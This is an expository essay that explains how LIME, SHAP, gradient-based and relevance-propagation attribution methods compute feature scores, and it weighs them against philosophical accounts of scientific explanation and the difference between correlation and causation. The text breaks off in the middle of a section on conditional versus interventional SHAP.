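# Why attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP fall short as scientific explanations for predictions

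## What LIME, SHAP and relevance scores compute

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each technique gives every feature, or input variable, a number for its contribution to the prediction. A feature might be a patient's age, a word or a pixel. Some authors call this relevance scoring. The explanations are post-hoc, meaning that an analyst produces them after training without changing the model. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether their scores count as scientific explanations of a prediction.

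*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The doctor also sees a short list of weighted symptoms, with sneezing and headache in green as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue in red as evidence against it.

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four models on 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from those who had not. LIME's chart for one person showed the predicted probability, a weight for each of the ten features, and the person's actual values. The four models were about equally accurate, but their charts differed because a feature's weight depends on the model as well as the person. Alcohol consumption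 counted towards a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two.

### LIME

LIME approximates the complex model near one input with a model simple enough to read, called a surrogate model.

LIME first divides the input into pieces that it can switch on or off. In a text the pieces are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. LIME then perturbs the input by making thousands of variants, each with a random selection of pieces switched off (a deleted word, a greyed-out patch), and gets the complex model's prediction for each one. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model with only a handful of features to the weighted predictions. This model's coefficients are the scores in the chart.

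As a formula, the explanation of the prediction for input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model and g is a candidate surrogate from a class G of simple models. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates L is a weighted squared error,

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

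where z is a variant, z′ its on-off code, D a measure of distance, and σ a width that sets how fast the weights fall away. Ω works as a hard cap: any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients is out. Finding the exact optimum under this cap is intractable, so LIME first picks K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

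LIME works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. Using 5,000 variants of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues explained each prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. They also tested the surrogate's faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any one text, so they knew which features a correct explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

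*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, acknowledges two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason, because the tone is everywhere in the image. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that fits it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines a further problem, which is that randomly sampling variants of the input adds uncertainty to the scores.

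### SHAP

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum together and have to divide it. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player the average of what that player adds on joining the group, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. With M players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of players who join before i in a given order, and v(S) is what the group S earns by itself.

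Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S have known values. SHAP averages over values for the unknown features drawn from background data. Conditional SHAP draws values that fit the known features, while interventional SHAP draws them regardless of the known features. When no feature is known, v is the average prediction.

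That average is the starting point from which SHAP measures everything, and it depends on the baseline. A baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, against which an attribution method compares a prediction. It can be a whole dataset or a single neutral input; *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the example of an empty string for a model that rates the sentiment of a text. The SHAP scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline:

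f(x) − φ₀ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M, where φ₀ is the average prediction

This property is completeness. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency.

Suppose the model is f = x₁ × x₂, the input is (1, 1), and each feature in the background data is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The model's output for this input is 1. With neither feature known, the expected output is 1/4, since only one of the four equally likely combinations gives 1. With one feature known to be 1, the expected output is 1/2. If x₁ is revealed first, it adds 1/4 and x₂ then adds the remaining 1/2. In the other order, the two amounts are swapped. Each feature's score is therefore the average, (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8, and the two scores sum to 3/4, the difference between the model's output of 1 and the initial expected output of 1/4.

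The scores depend on the baseline, even when the model and the input stay the same. For the same prediction, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 1/2. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline.

The example also shows that one SHAP score per feature can't reveal whether the features interact. The additive model 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5 outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), averages 1/4 over the background data and gives each feature a SHAP score of 3/8, exactly like the product. But changing one feature to 0 lowers the output to 0 in the product, where the two features work only together, and to 0.25 in the additive model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) says of the methods it compares that a single number for each feature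 leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

SHAP has a uniqueness theorem in its favour. Lundberg and Lee show that among additive attributions, which approximate the output as a constant plus one term per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall. The theorem determines how to divide the total for a given v, but not how v should represent an unknown feature.

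LIME's usual settings do not satisfy these conditions. Suppose LIME treats a switched-off feature as 0 in the product example and weights the four on-off combinations equally. The best-fitting surrogate is then −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2, which gives 3/4 at the very input where the model gives 1. Lundberg and Lee found weights that repair this. Their Kernel SHAP runs the same kind of regression as LIME but gives a variant with k of its M pieces switched on the weight

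(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces out of M. The weight is infinite when everything is on or everything is off, which forces the surrogate to match the model at both ends. With all the variants included, the regression then returns the Shapley values.

In practice, an analyst has to sample feature combinations, because their number doubles with every added feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the many shortcuts. A linear model with independent features needs no sampling, because the score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

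### Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

For a neural network, an analyst can also compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated an image classifier near a given image by a linear function, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the class score S with respect to the pixels. A saliency map shows the size of each entry of w as brightness. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score the most. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in this form. Like LIME, the method replaces the complex model with a linear one near a single input. For a linear model, a SHAP score is the gradient multiplied by the feature's difference from its average, and a saliency map leaves out that difference.

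Multiplying each gradient by its input value can reverse the ranking of features. Ancona and colleagues consider a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But the contributions to the final $115,000 are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the money came from the first. A gradient can also be zero for a feature that contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the network's only feature receives an attribution of zero.

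Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the input. For input x and baseline x′ the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For images the baseline is often a black picture. The scores satisfy completeness, by the fundamental theorem of calculus: adding up the slopes along a path gives the total climb, F(x) − F(x′). The method has a root in game theory too, since it is the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing the costs of a project. SHAP with a single baseline input switches features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the orders, whereas integrated gradients moves them all together in a straight line. The results can differ. For the function min(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 3)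 and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ the entire credit and Shapley gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation goes backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of relevance and hand it down one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes to each neuron i that feeds it the share

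Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum covers all of k's inputs. At the bottom every pixel holds a positive or negative score. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies the method to tissue images, red pixels count for a class and blue ones against it. The fixed total is the same idea as completeness in SHAP, with zero as the reference, and Lundberg and Lee class the method as one more additive attribution. Bach and colleagues point out that they define it by constraints, so several different rules qualify, with different results. One common variant has a simple equivalent. Ancona and colleagues prove that in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones, it amounts to multiplying each input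 by its gradient.

Relevance propagation can also be applied to the product example, because x₁ × x₂ equals the output of a single ReLU that adds its inputs and subtracts one when each input is 0 or 1.

| Method, for the input (1, 1) | Score of each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, baseline of four equally likely inputs | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME, four combinations weighted equally | 1/2 | 1 |
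| Gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, subtracted one left out | 1/2 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, subtracted one treated as an input | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the subtracted one receives a score of −1, which keeps the total at 1. Each row is correct by its own definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. An analyst always has to decide some of the following: what an absent feature means, what to compare with, which path to follow, which variants count as near, and what quantity to conserve.

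### Questions about the model and questions about the world

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) compares two cases. In the first, a bank's model turns down a loan application, and the applicant wants to know why and what to change. In the second, biologists train a model to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, using the activity of the patients' genes, and then inspect the model to find out which genes determine the response. The applicant cares about the bank's particular model because it made the decision. The biologists want to learn about the disease rather than their particular model, since many other models might have fitted the data equally well.

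The applicant is asking why the model gave this output (a model question), while the biologists are asking why the predicted thing happens in reality (a world question). A good answer to the first can be a bad answer to the second. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software's documentation, shows this with simulated customers of a subscription service. A model predicts who will renew, and SHAP gives a high number of reported bugs a positive score. This describes the model correctly, but it would mislead a manager who wanted to increase renewals, because in the simulation reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and running into one makes renewal less likely. The score is positive because customers who badly need the product both report more bugs and renew more often, and the model has no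 direct measure of need.

The two answers can also agree. In the same simulation, the scores for the state of the regional economy track its true effect quite well, because the economy varies independently of the other relevant factors.

Critics of attribution methods hold that the scores identify inputs that correlate with the output but omit the causes and mechanisms a scientific explanation must give. If they are right, a chart of scores shows neither how the model arrived at its prediction nor what produces the predicted event.

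The inventors of these methods mostly wanted to answer questions about the model, for practical purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a whole model, and by "explaining a prediction" they meant giving a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the output. Bach and colleagues wanted experts to be able to verify a classifier's reasoning. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to understand how a network's outputs depend on its inputs in order to improve the network, though they also hoped to extract rules from networks for use elsewhere. Lundberg and Lee went furthest beyond the model, listing support for "understanding of the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model correctly. Yet their 2017 paper counts any interpretable approximation of the original model as an explanation model. Lundberg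 also co-wrote the article on the subscription service, which warns against reading SHAP scores as causal effects.

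## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

Whether attribution scores leave out something essential to a scientific explanation depends on what such an explanation must include. Philosophers have proposed several answers since the 1940s, most in response to counterexamples to an earlier one.

### Deduction from laws

The modern debate starts from the account in Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, which leaves the mercury more room. It then rises quickly because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass.

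Hempel and Oppenheim call the sentence that describes the phenomenon the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. The explanans contains antecedent conditions C (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is in hot water) and general laws L (how glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). The explanandum E follows from them by logic:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ and L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

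Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). The explanans must entail the explanandum, contain laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment at least in principle, and be true. Hempel and Oppenheim chose to require truth rather than only strong evidence because, under the weaker requirement, an account could be a correct explanation until later evidence overturned it. They thought it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct.

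On this model, an explanation and a prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless someone with the same information could have predicted the event. Everyday explanations often fail this test. "The sugar disappeared because it was in hot tea" leaves out laws that could be filled in. When a critic traces features of an artist's work to a type of neurosis, nobody can supply the missing laws, and Hempel and Oppenheim say that such an account indicates at best a positive correlation and a direction for further research.

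Hempel extended the model to statistical laws in 1962. His main example, which Salmon recounts in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, is a patient called John Jones who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Most such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so the premises make the recovery highly probable rather than certain. But if Jones has a penicillin-resistant strain, another argument with true premises makes the same recovery highly improbable. Hempel therefore required, roughly, that the explanation use all the relevant information available about the case.

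### The flagpole, the barometer and the pills

Critics soon found arguments that met all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions but explained nothing. The best known is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ when the sun is at angle θ above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole has a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. Deducing the pole's height from the shadow and the angle is just as valid, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height, because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

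Temporal order raises a similar difficulty. An astronomer can deduce a lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon before it, or just as well from their positions after it. Hempel considered adding a rule about temporal order but decided against it.

In the barometer example, a storm follows whenever the reading drops sharply. We can predict the storm from the drop, but the drop doesn't explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Similarly, as Salmon points out, sailors before Newton knew how the tides varied with the moon's position and phase, and could have built a formally perfect deduction from that regularity. But they had no explanation of the tides until Newton supplied the causal connection.

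An argument can also fail as an explanation because it cites something irrelevant. In an example from Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971), John Jones is said to have avoided pregnancy for a year because he regularly took his wife's birth-control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are irrelevant, since men do not become pregnant with or without them. Henry Kyburg's example, in which table salt dissolves in water after someone casts a "dissolving spell" on it, has the same fault.

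Hempel's model also excludes some good explanations. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, but most of them, about three quarters, never get it. The infection explains a patient's paresis even though a doctor who knew of the infection should have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

### Statistical relevance

Salmon proposed replacing high probability with a difference in probability. He treats a request for explanation as a question of the form "Why is this x, which is an A, also a B?" To answer it, we divide the class A by factors that change the probability of B until no further division would change it. Salmon calls the resulting subclasses homogeneous. The explanation consists of the probability of B in each subclass and the subclass to which x belongs. It is not an argument, and it may assign the event a low probability.

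Taking birth control pills does not count as an explanation of why a man avoids pregnancy, because his probability of pregnancy is zero whether or not he takes them. Untreated syphilis does help explain paresis, because it raises the probability of paresis from zero to about a quarter. Salmon gives a similar example from physics. If one atom in an alloy of uranium and stable lead decays during a particular minute, the fact that it was uranium helps explain the decay, even though a given uranium atom is very unlikely to decay in any one minute.

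For the barometer Salmon borrowed an idea from Hans Reichenbach called screening off. In the class A, factor D screens off factor C from B if

P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C)

Suppose that atmospheric pressure falls over a wide area on 100 of 1,000 days, and that storms occur on 80 of those days and on no others. The barometer drops on 90 of the low-pressure days, 72 of them stormy, and a malfunction makes it drop on 10 other days. A drop in the reading then raises the probability of a storm from 8% to 72%, so the reading is statistically relevant. But the probability on low-pressure days is 80%, and it is still 80% (72 out of 90) when the barometer also drops, so the reading adds nothing once we know the pressure has fallen. If we start with the reading, however, learning that the pressure has fallen raises the probability from 72% to 80%. The fall in pressure therefore screens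 off the reading, but not vice versa, and Salmon's rule is to discard the factor that is screened off, which here is the reading.

This works only if somebody has measured the atmosphere. Salmon accepts that a symptom has some explanatory value as long as nobody knows that it is only a symptom. The flagpole also remains a problem because statistical relevance is symmetrical. If the height is relevant to the shadow, the shadow is also relevant to the height. In *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, Shalizi uses modern notation to show what is missing. Salmon's formulas contain only P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x, and not P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. Salmon did know the difference, and he appealed to experiments when he discussed screening off.

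### Causal processes and interventions

In the 1980s Salmon moved to an account in which an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that led to an event. A causal process can carry a mark. A scratch made on a moving ball stays with the ball, whereas a shadow distorted by a bump regains its shape once it has passed the bump. Salmon later defined interactions by the exchange of conserved quantities such as energy.

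This gives explanation a direction, but it brings back the problem of relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes a billiards cue that passes both momentum and blue chalk to the cue ball, which passes them to a second ball. Both are marks that a causal process carries, but only the momentum explains why the second ball moves. Tracing the process does not show which of the two is relevant.

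An intervention would show this, because wiping off the chalk would not change how the second ball moves, while striking the cue ball more gently would make the second ball move more slowly. Woodward (2000) builds his account on this idea. He holds that explanatory relationships are those that people could in principle use for manipulation and control, because they describe how the explanandum variable would change if other variables changed. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, independently of its usual causes.

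The same test deals with all three of the standard counterexamples:

- If someone saws a metre off the flagpole, the shadow shortens. If someone changes the shadow with a floodlight, the pole stays as it is.
- Holding the barometer's needle in place does not prevent the storm.
- If John Jones stops taking the pills, he still doesn't become pregnant.

The words "in principle" matter because nobody can move the moon. Newton's theory still implies that the moon would raise tides with about an eighth of the force if it were twice as far away. The sailors could not work that out from the regularity between moon and tides.

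Woodward also changes which generalisations an explanation can use. Hempel and Oppenheim required laws without exceptions, which are scarce outside physics. Michael Scriven had already objected that we can explain a burst car radiator without citing a law, by saying that the car had no antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10°F. For Scriven, the law that water expands as it freezes serves only to justify the explanation if someone doubts it. Woodward keeps a role for generalisations but allows them to hold within a limited domain and fail outside it. For example, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it fails when the weight is too great, but within its range it correctly gives how far the spring would stretch under a different weight.

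Woodward's condition does not require anyone to look inside the system. A person who knows that a switch turns on a light can say what intervening on the switch would do without knowing anything about the wiring.

### Mechanisms

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) is about molecular biology and neuroscience, where explaining a phenomenon usually means describing how parts produce it. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals another, the entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. Organisation covers where the parts are, how they fit together, and the order, rate and duration of the activities. For instance, the cells have to be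 close together for the transmitter to diffuse across.

If A → B → C represents a mechanism, each arrow must stand for an activity that scientists can specify, or the explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues accept that statistical relevance and generalisations linking inputs to outputs are useful for describing mechanisms. But they consider a description limited to entities, properties, inputs, outputs and changes of state impoverished, because it leaves out what the parts do.

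They illustrate this with the discovery of how cells make proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a scheme that showed where the chain forms and where the energy comes from, but had no step that could put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow to supply this step, suggesting that RNA has holes of different shapes that fit different amino acids. This mechanism was possible but false. The RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, turned out to be very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly, so holes in it could hardly account for the differences in their proteins. In the actual mechanism, messenger RNA carries the order, and transfer RNAs, each carrying an amino acid, bond to matching bases on it.

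Machamer and colleagues call a description of a mechanism a sketch if it has gaps, and a schema if it is abstract but scientists can fill it in with known parts and activities. They also recognise that explanations stop at what a field takes as basic. Molecular biologists, for example, take chemical bonding as basic and do not usually use quantum physics to explain it.

It is unclear how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, and instead describe how scientists use the term. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the mechanistic account needs more constraints on which causal relations, parts and levels of detail a good explanation includes.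 Listing many real components does not automatically explain a phenomenon.

### Unification

Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not say in general when deducing a law from other laws explains it. Deducing Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws explains Galileo's law, but deducing Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a "law" that just joins them to Boyle's law of gases explains nothing.

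Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science explains through unification, by reducing the number of independent phenomena that we have to accept as brute facts. Newton's principles do this because they account for the moon's motion, the tides and the paths of projectiles together. Simply joining Kepler's laws to Boyle's law doesn't unify them, since it leaves as many independent facts as before. Philip Kitcher developed Friedman's idea further. On Kitcher's view, an explanation is a deduction that belongs to the best systematisation of our knowledge, which is the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent patterns of argument.

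Kitcher uses this to deal with the counterexamples without putting causation into the definition. A pattern that explains dissolving by spells covers only salt under a spell, while a pattern based on chemical composition covers all salt. Explaining the heights of poles from their shadows would require an extra pattern for objects that happen to stand in the light, even though a pattern based on how people make things already covers those objects and the rest. The eclipse is harder for him because the laws of celestial mechanics work as well backwards as forwards, so a pattern that derives earlier positions from later ones appears to unify just as much. Unification captures the value of wide scope, but it doesn't reliably give the direction of an explanation.

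### Explanation as an answer to a question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, holds that explanatory power is a pragmatic virtue, which gives people a reason to use a theory but no additional reason to believe it. His account of explanation starts with the question someone asks. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than someone else ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back. "Because he was hungry" answers only the last of these.

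Van Fraassen represents a why-question as

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the statement the questioner assumes is true. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes Pₖ. R is the relevance relation, which specifies what sort of reason the questioner wants, such as preceding events, a motive or a function. A direct answer asserts that Pₖ is true, the other members of X are false, and some statement A that bears R to Pₖ and X is true.

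Whether untreated syphilis explains a man's paresis depends on the contrast. If his mother asks why he has the disease when his brothers do not, untreated syphilis is a good answer. But if everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis, it does not explain why he, rather than another member, has paresis.

Van Fraassen also argues that context can reverse the direction of explanation in the flagpole example. In his story, a man builds a tower where he killed the maid he loved. He makes it just high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. An answer to why the tower is so high can now mention the shadow. The example is less damaging to causal accounts than it may seem, because the man's plan caused the tower's height and the later shadows did not. Van Fraassen himself describes the change as a shift from one kind of cause to another.

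Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation, R. If any relation may count as relevance, someone can choose one that makes any truth an answer to any question. Van Fraassen does say that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it, but his theory then depends largely on an account of scientific relevance. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the broader view that context determines both the relevance relation and the contrast that make an explanation true. Van Fraassen's analysis is still useful because it shows that one has to know the question and the alternatives before judging an answer.

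### Truth and idealisation

Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation be true would, if applied strictly, exclude much of physics. A simple pendulum of length L has a period of T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes a weightless string, no air and a very small swing. No real pendulum satisfies all three assumptions, but the formula still explains why a longer pendulum swings more slowly.

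An idealisation is an assumption that a scientist knows to be false of a system but uses to explain it. Abstraction only leaves details out. A scientist explaining a pendulum's period might leave out the colour of the string, which is abstraction, and treat the string as weightless, which is idealisation. An idealisation is justified if the false assumption makes little difference to what is being explained and the scientist knows roughly when that stops being true. For example, the usual formula for a pendulum's period assumes small swings. It is wrong by about 0.2% for a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, but at 60 degrees the true period is about 7% longer than the formula gives.

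Physiologists can likewise ignore relativity in their mechanical calculations because the corrections are far too small to matter. That reasoning doesn't excuse Watson's holes in RNA, because the holes were supposed to put the amino acids in order, and that ordering was what needed explaining.

### Seven requirements

No single account imposes all of the following requirements, and their supporters disagree about which of them are essential.

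1. Relevance. The factors in the explanans must make a difference to the explanandum. Salmon requires a difference in probability and Woodward a difference under intervention. Van Fraassen lets the context select among scientifically relevant factors. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions let irrelevant factors through.
2. Direction from cause to effect. Salmon's later account, Woodward's and the mechanistic account all require this. Kitcher tries to derive the direction from unification, and Hempel did not require it.
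3. Answers to what would happen under intervention. This is Woodward's central condition. For Machamer and colleagues, interventions mainly provide evidence that a proposed mechanism is right.
4. Parts and their organisation. The mechanistic account requires both, along with the activities that connect the parts. Salmon's causal processes meet this in part, and Woodward does not require it.
5. Scope beyond the single case. Hempel and Oppenheim require general laws, and unificationists value wide scope most of all. Woodward accepts a generalisation with a limited range. Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to work regularly, though its schema may apply to only a few species.
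6. Truth, or a justified idealisation. Hempel and Oppenheim require truth, and so does Salmon in 1971. Van Fraassen requires a direct answer to be true but allows the theory behind it merely to fit everything observable. Allowing idealisations relaxes the requirement for the reasons above.
7. Testability. Hempel and Oppenheim state this separately, although they note that it already follows from their requirement of deduction. The other accounts mostly take it for granted.

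An account can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A light switch meets requirements 1, 2 and 3 but not 4. Watson's hypothesis about holes supplied parts and an organisation and was testable, but it was false. Abstraction and scope also vary separately. Machamer and colleagues point out that a schema for making proteins from viral RNA can be just as abstract as the standard one but apply to far fewer organisms.

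### Exceptions and disagreements

Some explanations are not causal. In the seventeenth century the Chevalier de Méré asked why a player who throws two dice 24 times has less than an even chance of getting a double six. The probability of missing it on one throw is 35/36, so the probability of missing it on all 24 is (35/36)²⁴, or about 50.9%, and the probability of getting at least one is 49.1%. With 25 throws it would be 50.6%. The explanation assumes that the dice are fair and the throws independent, and the rest is arithmetic. It has relevance and scope, and it shows what would be different with another throw, but it traces no causal process and describes no mechanism.

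Hempel denied that all deductive explanations are causal, and Machamer and colleagues do not claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) leaves recent work on non-causal explanation to a separate entry. Requirements 2, 3 and 4 therefore apply to explanations of what produced an event or how a system works, but not to every explanation.

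Philosophers also disagree about what a general theory of explanation could achieve. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, rejects limiting explanations to deductive ones, which show that an event had to happen, because physics strongly indicates that the world is not deterministic. Weber, De Vreese and Van Bouwel (2016) think that Hempel, Kitcher and Salmon all failed, and recommend what they call a pragmatic approach. Pluralists go further and deny that any one standard fits every science and question. They can still use the seven requirements by asking which ones a particular question calls for. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what an intervention would do, but may not need the molecular details.

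Understanding can also come before a full explanation. Newton derived the motions of the planets and the sea from gravity but declined to guess at its cause. Biologists learned something about how cells make proteins from Zamecnik's incomplete scheme, and the missing step showed them what to look for. But a false account can also give a sense of understanding. Machamer and colleagues hold that a description of a mechanism makes a phenomenon intelligible by showing how it could come about, whether or not it actually does so that way. One of their examples is the old, false idea that nerves carry signals by internal vibrations, which made nerve conduction intelligible.

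## Whether an attribution score reports a correlation or a cause

Critics often object that attribution methods find only correlations. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) review saliency maps, feature scores and local approximations like LIME's. They write that all of these "primarily focus on how a model's inputs correlate with its outputs". They hold that a satisfactory explanation must be causal, so they think such methods cannot establish what is responsible for a prediction.

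The objection that attribution scores report only correlations is sound for questions about why something happens in the world, but mostly wrong for questions about why a model gave its output, because LIME and SHAP change the model's inputs and record what happens to the output.

### Experiments on a model

LIME's changes to an input are interventions in Woodward's sense. In an ordinary email, whether the word "free" appears depends on what else the sender wanted to say. LIME instead deletes words at random, so its variants amount to a randomised experiment on the model. If the output is lower on average without the word, deleting the word lowered it. LIME's weights are rough estimates of such effects, since the surrogate keeps few features and may fit badly. A gradient is causal in the same limited way, since it describes the effect of a small change in one input.

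Khademi and Honavar's method treats each input in turn like a medical treatment and estimates its effect on the output from a sample of inputs and outputs. This requires assuming that no unmeasured variable influences both that input and the output. But they also assume that the analyst can see how the model responds to any input. Such an analyst can change the inputs and observe the output, as LIME does, without needing the first assumption.

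*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the causal reading precise by separating a real feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the corresponding input, such as the number a nurse types into the software. The inputs cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect one another. No other causal knowledge is needed to work out how the output changes when someone sets some of the inputs by hand.

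It doesn't answer every question about changing a feature. Suppose a bank's model uses the size of a loan and the monthly repayment. An applicant might ask:

- What would the model predict if someone typed in a smaller loan and left the repayment as it was? The analyst needs only the model.
- What would the model predict if I applied for a smaller loan? The repayment would fall too, so the answer depends on how the features affect one another.
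- Would I be less likely to default if I borrowed less? The answer depends on what causes people to default.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) writes the expected prediction after a real change to the features in S as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], and the expected real outcome Y as E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that interventional SHAP matches a causal model in which no feature depends on any other. For the loan, this would mean that the repayment doesn't depend on the amount borrowed.

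Sarpong and Commey state that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations, which can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is right if the applicant wants to know how a change in their real circumstances would affect the prediction, but the assumptions aren't needed to find the effect of changing a number on the form.

### Conditional and interventional SHAP

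SHAP's causal status also depends on how it fills in the features it treats as unknown. For a set S of known features, the two versions define the value v(S) as

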